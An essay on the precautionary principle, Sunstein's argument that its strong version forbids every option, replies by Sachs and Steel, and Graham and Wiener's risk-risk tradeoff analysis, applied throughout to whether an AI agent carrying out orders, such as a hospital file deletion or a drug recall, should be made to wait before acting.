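# Risk-Risk Tradeoffs, the Precautionary Principle and the Case for Slowing AI-Executed Instructions

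## What the precautionary principle says and why delay is disputed

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with possible serious harms before scientists have established whether they exist or how likely they are. Under the mildest rules, a government may not use lack of proof as a reason to delay protecting people or the environment. Under the strictest, nobody may begin a possibly harmful activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The principle took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and has since entered treaties, European Union law and several national legal systems. Its best-known critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that precautions create dangers of their own, so the strict version forbids every option, including the precaution itself.

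The same dispute bears on how fast an AI should carry out orders. Suppose a hospital administrator misreads the rules on how long patient files must be kept and orders the deletion of every file with no visit since 2020. Human staff would have needed several days, during which someone who knew the rules might have objected. An obedient AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction, finishes in seconds. The staff's slowness was an unintended safeguard, and the question is whether to restore it deliberately through an execution delay, a wait between the instruction and the AI's acting on it. The delay could allow time to catch mistakes by the AI's principal, the person or body whose instructions it carries out, such as the administrator here. But principals are often right, and the same delay would hold up an order to recall a contaminated drug.

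### From Vorsorge to Brussels

The German term is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for foresight and provision. According to von Koller (2021), in *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann*, the federal environment programme of 1971 aimed to prevent damage through *Vorsorge* and planning, whereas earlier policy had recorded damage and fought it afterwards. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a study for the European Parliament, writes that the legal principle originated when air pollution law was drafted in the same decade. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to an ideal of good household management in the "democratic socialism" of the 1930s. That date is odd, because democratic government in Germany ended in 1933, and the legislative record points to the 1970s. They are more helpful on the meaning of *Vorsorge*, which they say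 included leaving nature room to adjust because human understanding is fallible: "precaution presumes that mistakes can be made."

*Precautionary principle*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), distinguishes precaution from the narrower duty to prevent dangers, which applies once officials can foresee damage with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, when there are plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk may then have to refute those indications. The state's response must still be proportionate, and can range from collecting information to a ban.

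The first international text, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), was strict. It passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, according to Sands and Galizzi's *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature* (2012). Under the Charter, the proponents of an activity that poses a significant risk to nature must show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where nobody fully understands the possible adverse effects, such activities "should not proceed" (UN General Assembly, 1982).

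Ten years later, governments agreed on much less in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a state may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures." A state may still postpone a measure because it costs too much, or because the damage would be slight and reversible. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, complains of Rio's "triple negatives" and offers an affirmative wording. His version justifies action under uncertainty, lets the strength of evidence needed vary from case to case, and requires decision-makers to consider the pros and cons of both action and inaction, and who bears them.

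The next text came from outside government. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, scholars and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a statement that appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Rio had ruled out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing measures. The Wingspread statement made acting a duty, saying that precautionary measures "should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It dropped the conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective, and it put the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. It also called for an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action." Sunstein quotes the duty and the burden of proof but omits these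 last requirements, which make the statement look less like a simple rule of prohibition.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tried to turn the principle into administrative guidance, partly to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. Officials may invoke it only after they have identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation has failed to settle the risk. Any measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. Officials must examine the benefits and costs "of action or lack of action" and review the measure as the science develops. Doing nothing can be a legitimate response. The Commission notes that the law already reverses the burden of proof for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which companies may not sell without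 prior approval, but adds that this "cannot be made a general rule."

European practice has been looser than the Commission's guidance. *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle*, from Cranfield University, compared eight EU directives or regulations and seven court or council decisions. Some of the legislation required good evidence of harm and responded with soft measures such as codes of practice, while other laws imposed bans based on less evidence. The court and council decisions followed the guidance more closely.

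### Weak and strong versions

Writers usually sort these texts into weak and strong versions. Under the weak version, lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protective measures. Rio is the standard example. Under the strong version, a possible serious harm requires restriction unless the activity's proponents show that it is safe. Sunstein quotes a strong version that Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, gave the US Senate in 2002: decision-makers should prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur."

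Sunstein accepts the weak version and calls it a truism, but a useful one because people sometimes demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real. Sunstein also finds the Commission's guidance largely sensible, though he objects to its view that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations, because a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense. He argues against a rule that demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He therefore disagrees with official European policy less than the slogans suggest.

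The strictness of a strong version depends heavily on what the proponent has to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats it as a misconception that proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty. On its account, they must prove safety to some threshold, whereas previously opponents had to prove harm to some threshold. Blackwelder's wording comes close to demanding absolute certainty. A drug regulator's approval process also reverses the burden of proof, but it plainly does not require certainty, because no drug could then be approved.

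The two labels cover a range of positions. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four variants, in a scheme that Sunstein reproduces. The variants are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same case. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and the solvent might do substantial harm.

- Non-preclusion: the absence of scientific certainty about the harm does not prevent the regulator from limiting the discharge.
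- Margin of safety: the regulator sets the limit below the level at which studies have found or predicted adverse effects.
- Best available technology: the factory must install the best treatment equipment there is, unless it can show that the solvent presents no appreciable risk.
- Prohibition: the factory may not discharge the solvent at all, unless it can show the same thing.

Only the last two put the burden of proof on the factory, and only the last stops the activity. Sunstein concludes from the list that every regulatory tool has its own precautionary principle. A regulator could respond to uncertain risks by requiring companies to disclose them, for instance, or by imposing a tax. A compulsory wait is another such tool, and it is milder than a prohibition because it ends.

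### Three parts and three jobs

Any version of the principle must specify three things before anyone can apply it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, following earlier analysts, lists them in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* as a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The economist Alan Randall, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, expresses the same structure as a formula: if a threat is graver than some level *T*, and the evidence for it exceeds some level *E*, the response should be stronger than some level *R*. In the Rio text, *T* is serious or irreversible damage, *E* is something short of full certainty, and *R* is whatever is cost-effective. The lower limit on *E* is the plausibility threshold, the minimum credibility a threat needs before the principle applies to it. Even Sunstein's strong version has one, since nobody thinks the principle should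 apply to a risk just because someone takes it seriously.

The three settings depend on one another. Weak evidence can justify an inexpensive, reversible remedy, but a ban on a valuable product needs stronger evidence. Anyone proposing an execution delay has to choose the same three settings: which orders could do enough harm to qualify, what sign of a possible mistake is enough to trigger the delay, and how long the AI waits.

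Versions of the principle also differ in what they govern. Some are rules for choosing an action, usually maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Its defenders apply it only under restrictive conditions. Other versions set a standard of evidence. For example, toxicologists commonly estimate an acceptable human dose of a substance by dividing the exposure that proved acceptable in animals by 100, which builds caution into the estimate before officials make any decision. Critics worry that a general rule of giving extra weight to evidence of danger could distort people's beliefs in the long run. A third group governs procedure, such as who carries the burden of proof, who takes part in the decision and which arguments count. Rio's Principle 15 fits this group well because it rules out one argument for waiting but leaves the choice of measure open.

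In the hospital case, each of these jobs leads to a different rule. One rule could require the AI to hold all mass deletions for a day, which settles what the AI does. Another could require stronger confirmation that the administrator intends the order as written, and a third could require a second person to read the order before the AI carries it out. Only the first rule fixes a delay in advance, though the others will usually cause one.

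### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, like someone betting on a fair die. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no usable probabilities. For example, someone who lends money to a new neighbour knows that the neighbour may or may not repay it, but has little basis for estimating the odds. Under ignorance, the decision-maker doesn't know some of the possible outcomes. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1950 could not have known that it might damage the ozone layer, because the first clear warning about the refrigerant gases came in 1974.

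Real cases seldom fit neatly into one category. Regulators assessing a new chemical often have a rough idea of how likely harm is, but not one precise enough to use in a calculation. Steel has argued that "scientific uncertainty" in the treaties covers such cases too. In discussions of risk-risk tradeoffs, "risk" has the looser meaning of any chance of harm.

### Two risks and two errors

Surgeons often give patients antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection. Infection is the target risk, the one the precaution is meant to reduce. Heavy use of antibiotics also favours resistant bacteria, and resistance is a countervailing risk, one the precaution creates or increases. A choice in which reducing the target risk raises a countervailing risk is a risk-risk tradeoff. The philosopher Per Sandin used this example to argue that a precaution makes sense relative to a context, and that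 before surgery the relevant danger is infection. Steel seems right to disagree. Someone deciding on best practice for prescribing has no good reason to disregard a plausible and significant harm because it lies outside that context.

Tradeoffs arise even when a precaution has no side effects, because whoever decides what may go ahead can make two kinds of error. They can block something safe, as when antivirus software quarantines a harmless program, or allow something harmful, as when the software misses a virus. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* calls the first a regulatory "false positive" and the second a "false negative." Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false positives, since a false finding misleads later research. Some defenders of precaution want regulators to guard mainly against false negatives, arguing that mistaking a dangerous substance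 for a safe one can be disastrous. With a fixed amount of evidence, a gatekeeper who makes fewer errors of one kind will generally make more of the other.

An execution delay can fail to prevent harm, and it can also cause harm. If the delay is too short, or if nobody reviews the order during it, the hospital's files are still lost. If the delay also applies to the drug recall, nurses keep giving patients a contaminated medicine while the AI waits.

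The precautionary texts do not settle whether to favor delay here, partly because they were written against a different kind of delay. The governments at Rio worried about states that postponed protection. With an obedient AI, the delay is itself the protection, and it postpones the principal's own order. A defender of delay can still find support in the idea behind the texts. The OECD, citing the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, describes prevention as managing risk and precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. On that description, a wait is justified by what people learn during it, just as the staff's slow days protected the files only because a person who knew the rules was reading them.

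The European Environment Agency observed in 2001 that preventive action usually has tangible, short-term costs, whereas the costs of failing to act are less tangible and come later, which biases governments towards inaction. This contrast may be less sharp for AI-executed instructions. Everyone who gives an order will notice the wait, but the harm from not waiting may also be tangible and appear quickly. An administrator can discover the next morning that files were deleted in error. If a delay catches the error first, the withdrawn order is evidence that the delay helped.

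## The argument that strong precaution forbids every option

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule that its AI must wait whenever carrying out an order might harm someone. The rule would delay the mistaken order to delete patient files. But when the order is to recall a contaminated drug, waiting might also harm someone, so the concern behind the rule also counts against waiting. Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle has this problem in most real disputes over regulation. He made the argument briefly in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), fully in his 2003 article, and at greater length in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all," whereas other critics had complained that it leads to bad policies.

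Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under the strong version, officials must regulate anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The threat has to pass only a minimal plausibility threshold.
2. In the cases that regulators argue about, every option carries a possible risk of this kind, whether the option is strict regulation, mild regulation or none.
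3. The principle makes no exception for risks that regulation itself creates.
4. The principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.
5. A principle that forbids every option cannot help anyone choose among them.

Conclusion: the strong version gives no guidance, and regulators should reject it.

Sunstein does not state the third step separately, but the argument fails without it. The argument does not apply to the weak version of the principle, which he accepts as a truism.

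A more familiar objection to precaution is its expense, since a society that paid to remove every remote danger would soon be poor. Sunstein finds this convincing but incomplete, because poverty is also a danger that a consistent precautionary principle would have to guard against. He accepts that paying for protection against small risks can be reasonable. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is only $19.80, and they buy insurance for the same reason. But a regulation differs from an insurance premium if paying for it might itself kill someone. In that case the strong principle, as Sunstein wrote in *Precautions & nature* (2008), "condemns the very steps that it requires."

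### Three routes from precaution to harm

The argument depends on whether every option carries a risk to health, safety or the environment. Sunstein describes three ways a precaution can create such a risk.

In the simplest case, a precaution deprives people of a benefit. A ban on genetically modified crops would guard against ecological damage that nobody can rule out, but it would also withhold "golden rice", a modified crop that might improve health in developing countries. The best-known example is slow approval of new medicines.

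A precaution can also push people towards a substitute with dangers of its own. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court noted that many of the likely replacements were also known to cause cancer. A ban on nuclear power raises the same worry if coal takes its place.

The third route is money. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a regulation that raises prices or eliminates jobs may shorten lives even if it has no other side effect. For example, a family with a higher water bill might put off seeing a doctor. This route strengthens the argument most because it covers any expensive regulation, including one that takes away nothing useful and doesn't push people toward a dangerous substitute.

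The same difficulty can arise before anyone has chosen a measure. When the EPA lacks good data on small doses of a toxic substance, it assumes that no dose is safe and that harm rises in proportion to the dose. Some toxicologists, however, have reported that many substances that are harmful in large doses are beneficial in small ones (hormesis). If they are right about a particular substance, a regulator who removes the last traces of it will cause illness. Sunstein takes no position on how common hormesis is. He asks which assumption is precautionary when low doses might either help or harm, and the strong version of the principle does not settle the question.

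He needs to show only that each of these harms is possible, because the strong version requires action whenever harm is possible. This makes the second step of the argument easy to defend, but it also means the step establishes very little about how large or how likely the harms of precaution are.

### The arsenic limit

Sunstein's main numerical example is the limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which the Clinton administration proposed cutting from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year. Scientists disagreed about the danger of low doses, and estimates of the lives saved each year ranged from 5 to 112.

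The spending might also cause deaths. The estimated number is $200 million divided by the amount of spending that leads to one death. Sunstein cites two estimates of that amount. Ralph Keeney's 1990 figure of $7.25 million implies about 28 deaths a year, and a 2000 figure of $15 million from Robert Hahn and colleagues implies about 13. Sunstein's 2002 article also mentions an estimate of $50 million, which implies 4. The table subtracts these deaths from the lives that the limit would save.

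| Spending that leads to one death | Deaths from $200 million a year | Net effect if the limit saves 5 lives | Net effect if the limit saves 112 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 million | 28 | 23 lives lost | 84 lives saved |
| $15 million | 13 | 8 lives lost | 99 lives saved |
| $50 million | 4 | 1 life saved | 108 lives saved |

If the limit saves only 5 lives, it does more harm than good unless it takes at least $40 million of spending to cause a death. If it saves more than about 28, it prevents more deaths than it causes on every estimate. The figures leave out a further danger. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA in 2001, said the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies in the West and Midwest to close. Their customers then dug private wells and drank water that was worse than before.

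A regulator who applies the strong version cannot choose either option here, because keeping the old limit might cause more than a hundred deaths a year and tightening it might cause more deaths than it prevents. Someone willing to compare the numbers in the table still seems to have a basis for choosing, since the possible gain is several times the possible loss and better research on low doses would narrow the range. Sunstein agrees that proponents could amend the principle to allow such comparisons, but he argues that it would then resemble the ordinary weighing of health benefits against health harms that the risk analysts John Graham and Jonathan Wiener recommend.

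The link between spending and mortality is the weakest part of the calculation. Sunstein endorses none of the figures, says that researchers dispute both the effect and its causes, and claims only that "reasonable people believe in that association." Economists Paul Portney and Robert Stavins argued in 1994 that the costs of regulation might damage health but were unlikely to do so. The estimates above differ by a factor of seven, and the figure from 2000 implies half as many deaths as the one from 1990. Even a reliable average could mislead, because the number of deaths depends on who pays. One study found that a regulation causes twice as many deaths when its costs fall on the poorest fifth of the population as when they fall on the richest fifth.

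There are also more basic reasons to doubt the death toll. Some people are poor because they are ill, so the correlation between wealth and health overstates how much losing income harms health. And much of the $200 million becomes income for the people who build and run the treatment plants. Rejecting a regulation because of a death toll calculated this way would be unwise. But the strong version of the precautionary principle tells officials to act on speculative evidence, so its defenders cannot consistently dismiss the link between lost income and deaths because it is unproven.

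### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that people use the strong version confidently, even if it forbids everything, because they see only some of the risks. He traces this narrow view to five habits of mind.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not. A new hazard feels like a loss, whereas the benefits of a banned product are gains that people never received and hardly miss. Many people also believe that nature is benign, so they look for danger mainly in what humans have added. Most of the public thinks that natural chemicals are safer than manufactured ones, but 85% of toxicologists in one survey disagreed. By one estimate that Sunstein cites, radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from human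 sources.

The next two habits concern probability. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. This shortcut is often sensible, since the past is a fair guide to the future, but it makes people worry more about dramatic dangers, such as air crashes, than dull ones, such as heat waves. Probability neglect goes further, because people who are picturing a harm hardly consider its odds. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10.

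Sunstein regards the last habit, system neglect, as the broadest. People tend to assume they can change one part of a system without affecting the rest. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to improve life in a simulated region through measures such as drilling wells, vaccinating children and caring for cattle. Many, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters, for instance by increasing the herds without foreseeing that the cattle would overgraze the land. The few who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or considered the whole system.

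This kind of neglect can end abruptly when the drawbacks of a precaution become visible. In 1993 parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. Similarly, opinion polls in 1998 found that 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming, but 52% said they would oppose it if it cost the average household $50 a month.

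The experiments show that these habits exist, but none tested officials applying the precautionary principle, so Sunstein is inferring the connection. His explanation also does not count against any particular precaution. He thinks, for example, that the facts justify aggressive controls on greenhouse gases, even if some supporters of those controls have neglected the odds.

### Habits that favour too little precaution

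Sunstein also discusses several habits that lead people to take too few precautions. People tend to be unrealistically optimistic. They give too little attention to harms far in the future and play down risks that are unpleasant to think about, as when workers in a dangerous trade persuade themselves that the job is safe. If officials share these weaknesses, a principle that is one-sided in theory could still improve their decisions.

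The legal scholar David Dana uses this idea to defend the principle. According to Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Dana argues that the principle can correct people's judgment when they must choose between a sure loss now and an uncertain loss later. Regulation often presents this choice. A factory that must install a filter pays for it this year, but the illnesses the filter might prevent are decades away. Loss aversion then works against precaution, because the loss people feel is the cost of the filter.

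Sunstein accepts that the principle sometimes does good in this way, but gives two reasons why that is not enough. Health and the environment are often at stake on both sides, as with nuclear power, so a general reminder to protect them does not favour either side. And the people who would gain from a new technology may be as easy to overlook as its victims. For example, the poor would benefit most from cheaper and more nutritious crops, but they have little influence on European food policy.

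Dana's defence partly survives these answers. Which bias is stronger depends on the case. People are likely to overreact to a vivid threat when the burden of avoiding it is spread thinly or hidden, and to underreact to a slow, invisible harm when preventing it requires an immediate sacrifice. A rule that favours protection helps in the second situation and does harm in the first, so whoever applies it must examine the burdens of precaution as well as the threat to know which situation they are in. Dana shows that the principle can be useful, but does not answer the charge that its strong version contradicts itself.

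### Raising the threshold or widening the frame

Some replies do address the contradiction. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) answer similar criticisms from earlier critics. One charge was that the principle is absolutist and forces people to worry about absurdly unlikely events. They imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives a person one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of developing cancer over a 70-year life. An absolutist would have to ban it. They reply that a sensible version of the principle states how much evidence it requires, or ignores risks below some very low probability. To apply such a cut-off, a regulator only needs to know whether the probability of harm is below it.

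A plausibility threshold rules out far-fetched scenarios, such as taking tomorrow off work and starting a world war. It does little to answer Sunstein's objection, since the version of the principle he attacked already had one. Steel explains that no fixed threshold can solve the problem, because whenever the harm from the precaution also passes the threshold, the principle recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. In the arsenic case, a threshold low enough to include the worst estimates of deaths from the water may also include the deaths caused by the spending.

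Another charge was that precaution creates new risks. A poor country that bans a pesticide to protect the environment may lose its harvest and suffer a famine. Sandin and colleagues blame how people frame the decision. Someone who considers only the pesticide's effects on wildlife will choose badly under any rule, including the standard rule of maximising expected benefit. The remedy is to consider nutrition and health too.

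Sandin and colleagues are right that any rule gives poor advice when the frame is too narrow, but widening the frame helps some rules more than others. Once the famine is in view, someone who maximises expected benefit can compare it with the damage to wildlife and reach one answer. Someone who applies the strong version of the principle now has two prohibitions instead of one. Steel makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that changing the frame does not answer critics who accuse the principle of giving contradictory advice within a single frame. Sandin and colleagues also concede that the principle may lead decision-makers to concentrate on one conspicuous threat, and they conclude that people should apply it to precautionary measures as well. This is sound advice, but it grants the third step of Sunstein's argument, that risks from regulation count like any others.

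Some philosophers have tried to resist that step by appealing to ordinary morality. Most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, so perhaps the harms of a dangerous activity should count for more than the benefits people lose when it stops. Steel replies that a government also acts when it regulates. If it causes deaths by banning a pesticide, it has done harm, whereas its duty to protect people from the pesticide is only a duty to do good. The distinction therefore tends to favour not regulating, the opposite of what these philosophers wanted.

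### Shifting the burden of proof

Sachs defends the strong version directly, which few legal scholars had done. He accuses Sunstein of attacking a caricature drawn from obscure and extreme statements, such as Blackwelder's testimony to the Senate and the declaration of the first European Seas at Risk Conference in 1994. Sachs's version applies only to serious threats, and it makes regulation a presumption that the activity's proponent can overcome by proving what the law requires. The proponent might have to show that the risk is insubstantial, that the benefits outweigh the harms, or that the activity meets set standards.

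The complaint about caricature is partly fair. In 2003 Sunstein wrote that his definition matched the views of many of the principle's strongest supporters, but in *Laws of Fear*, as Sachs notes, he allowed that it might describe "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall adds that most versions apply only to severe dangers and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. But the contradiction arises whenever both dangers are serious enough to trigger the principle, even if one is larger, and a threat of famine or of 28 deaths a year would be serious enough on most definitions. If defenders answer that the larger danger should then decide, they have begun to weigh risks against each other.

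Sachs's better reply is that some laws already work as he proposes. In the United States, as in Europe, a company needs approval before it can sell a new drug or pesticide. Similarly, a firm may not store hazardous waste for long periods until it has shown that it will meet standards for construction, monitoring and emergencies. Regulators regularly approve products under these schemes, so the presumption does not paralyse them. Sachs describes the presumption as a "hold" that lasts until the proponent has made its case, and notes that it may be milder than a ban. For example, the law could require a warning label in the meantime. A delay in executing an order would have the same structure if the principal could end it by showing that the order was sound.

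These schemes work because the law assigns the burden of proof in advance. A manufacturer must justify its chemical, but nobody has to prove that keeping it off the market is safe. This removes the contradiction by not applying the principle equally to regulation. It also leaves the schemes open to Sunstein's criticism that the principle gives guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

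Sachs also answers that legislators should try to identify the opportunity costs, countervailing risks and side benefits of such a law before they pass it. He adds that legislators and their staff have little capacity for the detailed calculations that critics want. That is true, but they should still make a rough comparison. He also accepts that the strong version should not govern every risk, and that the standard of proof could be a cost-benefit test that the company has to pass. The strong version can therefore be a workable way to run a regulatory scheme, but legislators still have to decide which activities the scheme should cover, and that requires considering what it will prevent people from doing.

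### Proportionality

Steel takes the charge of contradiction more seriously than most defenders do. He says critics pose a dilemma for the precautionary principle, in which a weak version is trivial and a strong one is incoherent. He answers the charge of triviality by treating the weak version as a rule about how officials may make decisions, which bars any method that scientific uncertainty can bring to a halt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this would exclude cost-benefit analysis where nobody can supply the probabilities it needs. That is a real constraint, and past governments have often broken it by citing the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

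His answer to the charge of incoherence is a precise account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. Other defenders had pointed out that the principle can recommend measures milder than a ban. Steel thinks that this misses the point, because a mild measure can also have harmful effects that trigger the principle. He uses "version" for a statement that combines one harm condition, one knowledge condition and one remedy, and he sets two requirements:

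- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the test of consistency, officials should prefer the less costly.

In the arsenic case, the version "if a policy might cause deaths, do not adopt it" would fail the test because it rules out both the old limit and the new one, since the spending the new limit requires might also cause deaths. Another version is "if there is substantial scientific evidence that a policy causes deaths, replace it with a feasible alternative." If the evidence against arsenic meets that standard and the evidence against spending does not, this version supports a stricter limit without also ruling it out. If limits of 10 and 5 parts per billion both passed, efficiency would be a reason to choose whichever cost less.

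Steel's reply succeeds where a fixed threshold fails because it tests the proposed precaution, whereas a threshold only screens threats before the principle applies. He applies the version of the principle that recommended the precaution to the precaution itself, and rejects any combination in which the version forbids what it recommended. The fourth step of Sunstein's argument then no longer follows, because a carefully chosen version need not forbid every option, even though every option may carry some risk. The test can also exclude policies that people defend as precautions. Steel writes that the principle cannot justify a preemptive war if no version can consistently recommend it, and he gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

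More than one version of the precautionary principle can meet the consistency requirement. An opponent of the arsenic limit could propose a version that counts only harms from public spending. It would recommend against the limit, and it would be consistent because rejecting the limit requires no public spending. To reject this version, one has to argue that deaths from poisoned water matter as much as deaths from poverty, which does not follow from consistency alone. Steel says that the details of each case should guide the choice and that officials should avoid versions that turn uncertainty into paralysis, but this leaves a good deal to judgment.

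He also concedes much of what Sunstein wanted. Applying the consistency test requires first asking what harm the precaution might do and how good the evidence for that harm is. The hospital would have to ask the same about its waiting rule. A version that delays an order when there are signs of a mistake and the damage would be permanent could justify holding the deletion for a day, but not holding the drug recall if patients might die during the wait, because waiting would then also threaten permanent damage.

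## The view that all the risks should be weighed together

Steel's consistency test requires officials to ask what harm a precaution might do. John Graham, a risk analyst who later oversaw federal regulation for President George W. Bush, and the law professor Jonathan Wiener had already built a method around that question in their book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). Officials estimate how each option would raise or lower every important risk, then look for the option that reduces overall risk the most. This avoids Sunstein's contradiction because officials compare the dangers on each side, and no risk triggers an automatic prohibition.

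Graham and Wiener want to keep precautions and make them safer. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener considers it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had done more good than harm. He takes medicine as his model. A Harvard team that studied over 30,000 hospital records in New York found that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and that 14% of those injuries were fatal, yet nobody concludes that hospitals should close. Wiener rejects the rule "do no harm" because it would exclude most effective treatments, but he also thinks side effects shouldn't be ignored. His goal is the largest possible reduction in the target risk after subtracting any increase in countervailing risks.

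Wiener also argues that both political sides share the concern. Conservatives tend to cite the side effects of environmental rules, while liberals tend to cite those of dams, police tactics and long prison sentences. Police chases in California in 1994, for example, killed 39 people, 12 of them bystanders.

### Four kinds of side effect

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

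| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Graham's chapter on fuel-economy standards for American cars describes an offset, according to *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), Esty's review of the book. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to run, so their owners drive more and use up part of the fuel saved. The standards also make new cars more expensive, which encourages people to keep older ones that use more fuel. The chapter also describes a transformation, in which standards that reduced air pollution exposed people on the road to a greater risk of injury. Manufacturers responded to the standards by making cars smaller, and smaller cars gave less protection in a crash.

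Two other chapters concern substitution. People who eat more fish to protect their hearts also consume traces of toxic chemicals that can cause cancer. Paul Anderson and Wiener found that this risk was tiny compared with the benefit to the heart. Putting less chlorine in water makes cancer less likely but infection more likely, and Susan Putnam and Wiener concluded that the infections would probably outweigh the cancers prevented. A side effect's place in the table therefore does not determine whether the precaution is worthwhile.

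Recycling lead batteries is an example of a transfer. According to Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), this may merely shift the danger of lead poisoning onto people who work at or live near the smelter. Transfers and transformations raise a question of fairness, because some people bear a new risk so that others are protected. The hospital's waiting rule can raise the same question, since the patients whose files it protects may not be the ones a delayed drug recall endangers.

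Graham and Wiener give three main reasons why regulators miss such effects. The people who will bear the new risk may have no voice in the decision. Officials are as prone as anyone to the availability heuristic, so an oil spill alarms them more than the steady harm from burning coal. An agency with a narrow legal mandate may have no authority to consider a risk outside it. Esty blames this last problem more on Congress, which writes laws piecemeal, than on the agencies.

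A regulator can weigh the side effects of a precaution and still keep it. The EPA wanted a stricter limit on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light. Industry groups objected that less ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA replied that the law let it consider only the harm a pollutant does, but in 1999 a federal appeals court rejected this reading as "bizarre" for a statute about health. The agency then studied the extra harm and in 2001 kept the new limit, judging the harm negligible compared with the benefits. Some economists criticised the quality of that study.

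### How to weigh the risks

*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) lists the attributes that officials should compare, including the severity and probability of each harm, who bears it, when it occurs and how uncertain the evidence is. Airbags are a useful test because there are figures for both the lives they saved and the deaths they caused. According to US government figures that Wiener cites, by 1997 driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

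The first step is to compare the size of the harms. Measured in lives, passenger airbags saved about five people for each one they killed. The harms can also be measured in years of life. If each person saved gained 40 years and each child killed lost 70, the airbags saved 6,560 years and took away 2,240, a ratio of about three to one. The airbags still saved more than they took away, but in a closer case the choice of unit would determine the result.

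The airbag figures count events that have already happened, but a regulator usually has to decide beforehand, and so must multiply the size of each harm by its chance of occurring. The chemicals in fish matter so little because, although cancer may be as bad as a heart attack, eating the fish is much less likely to cause cancer than to prevent a heart attack.

The regulator then has to consider how many people are exposed and who they are. The passenger airbags saved more people than they killed, but a total of lives saved and lost doesn't show that the people killed were children, who had not chosen the car. The Harvard study also found that medical injuries were more common among patients without insurance and in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods, even after the researchers allowed for other factors.

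The evidence may also be firmer on one side. Investigators can identify a child whom an airbag killed, but the number of lives saved has to be estimated by considering what would have happened without airbags. It is sensible to check how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the answer. Here it would have to be about five times too high for the deaths to equal the lives saved.

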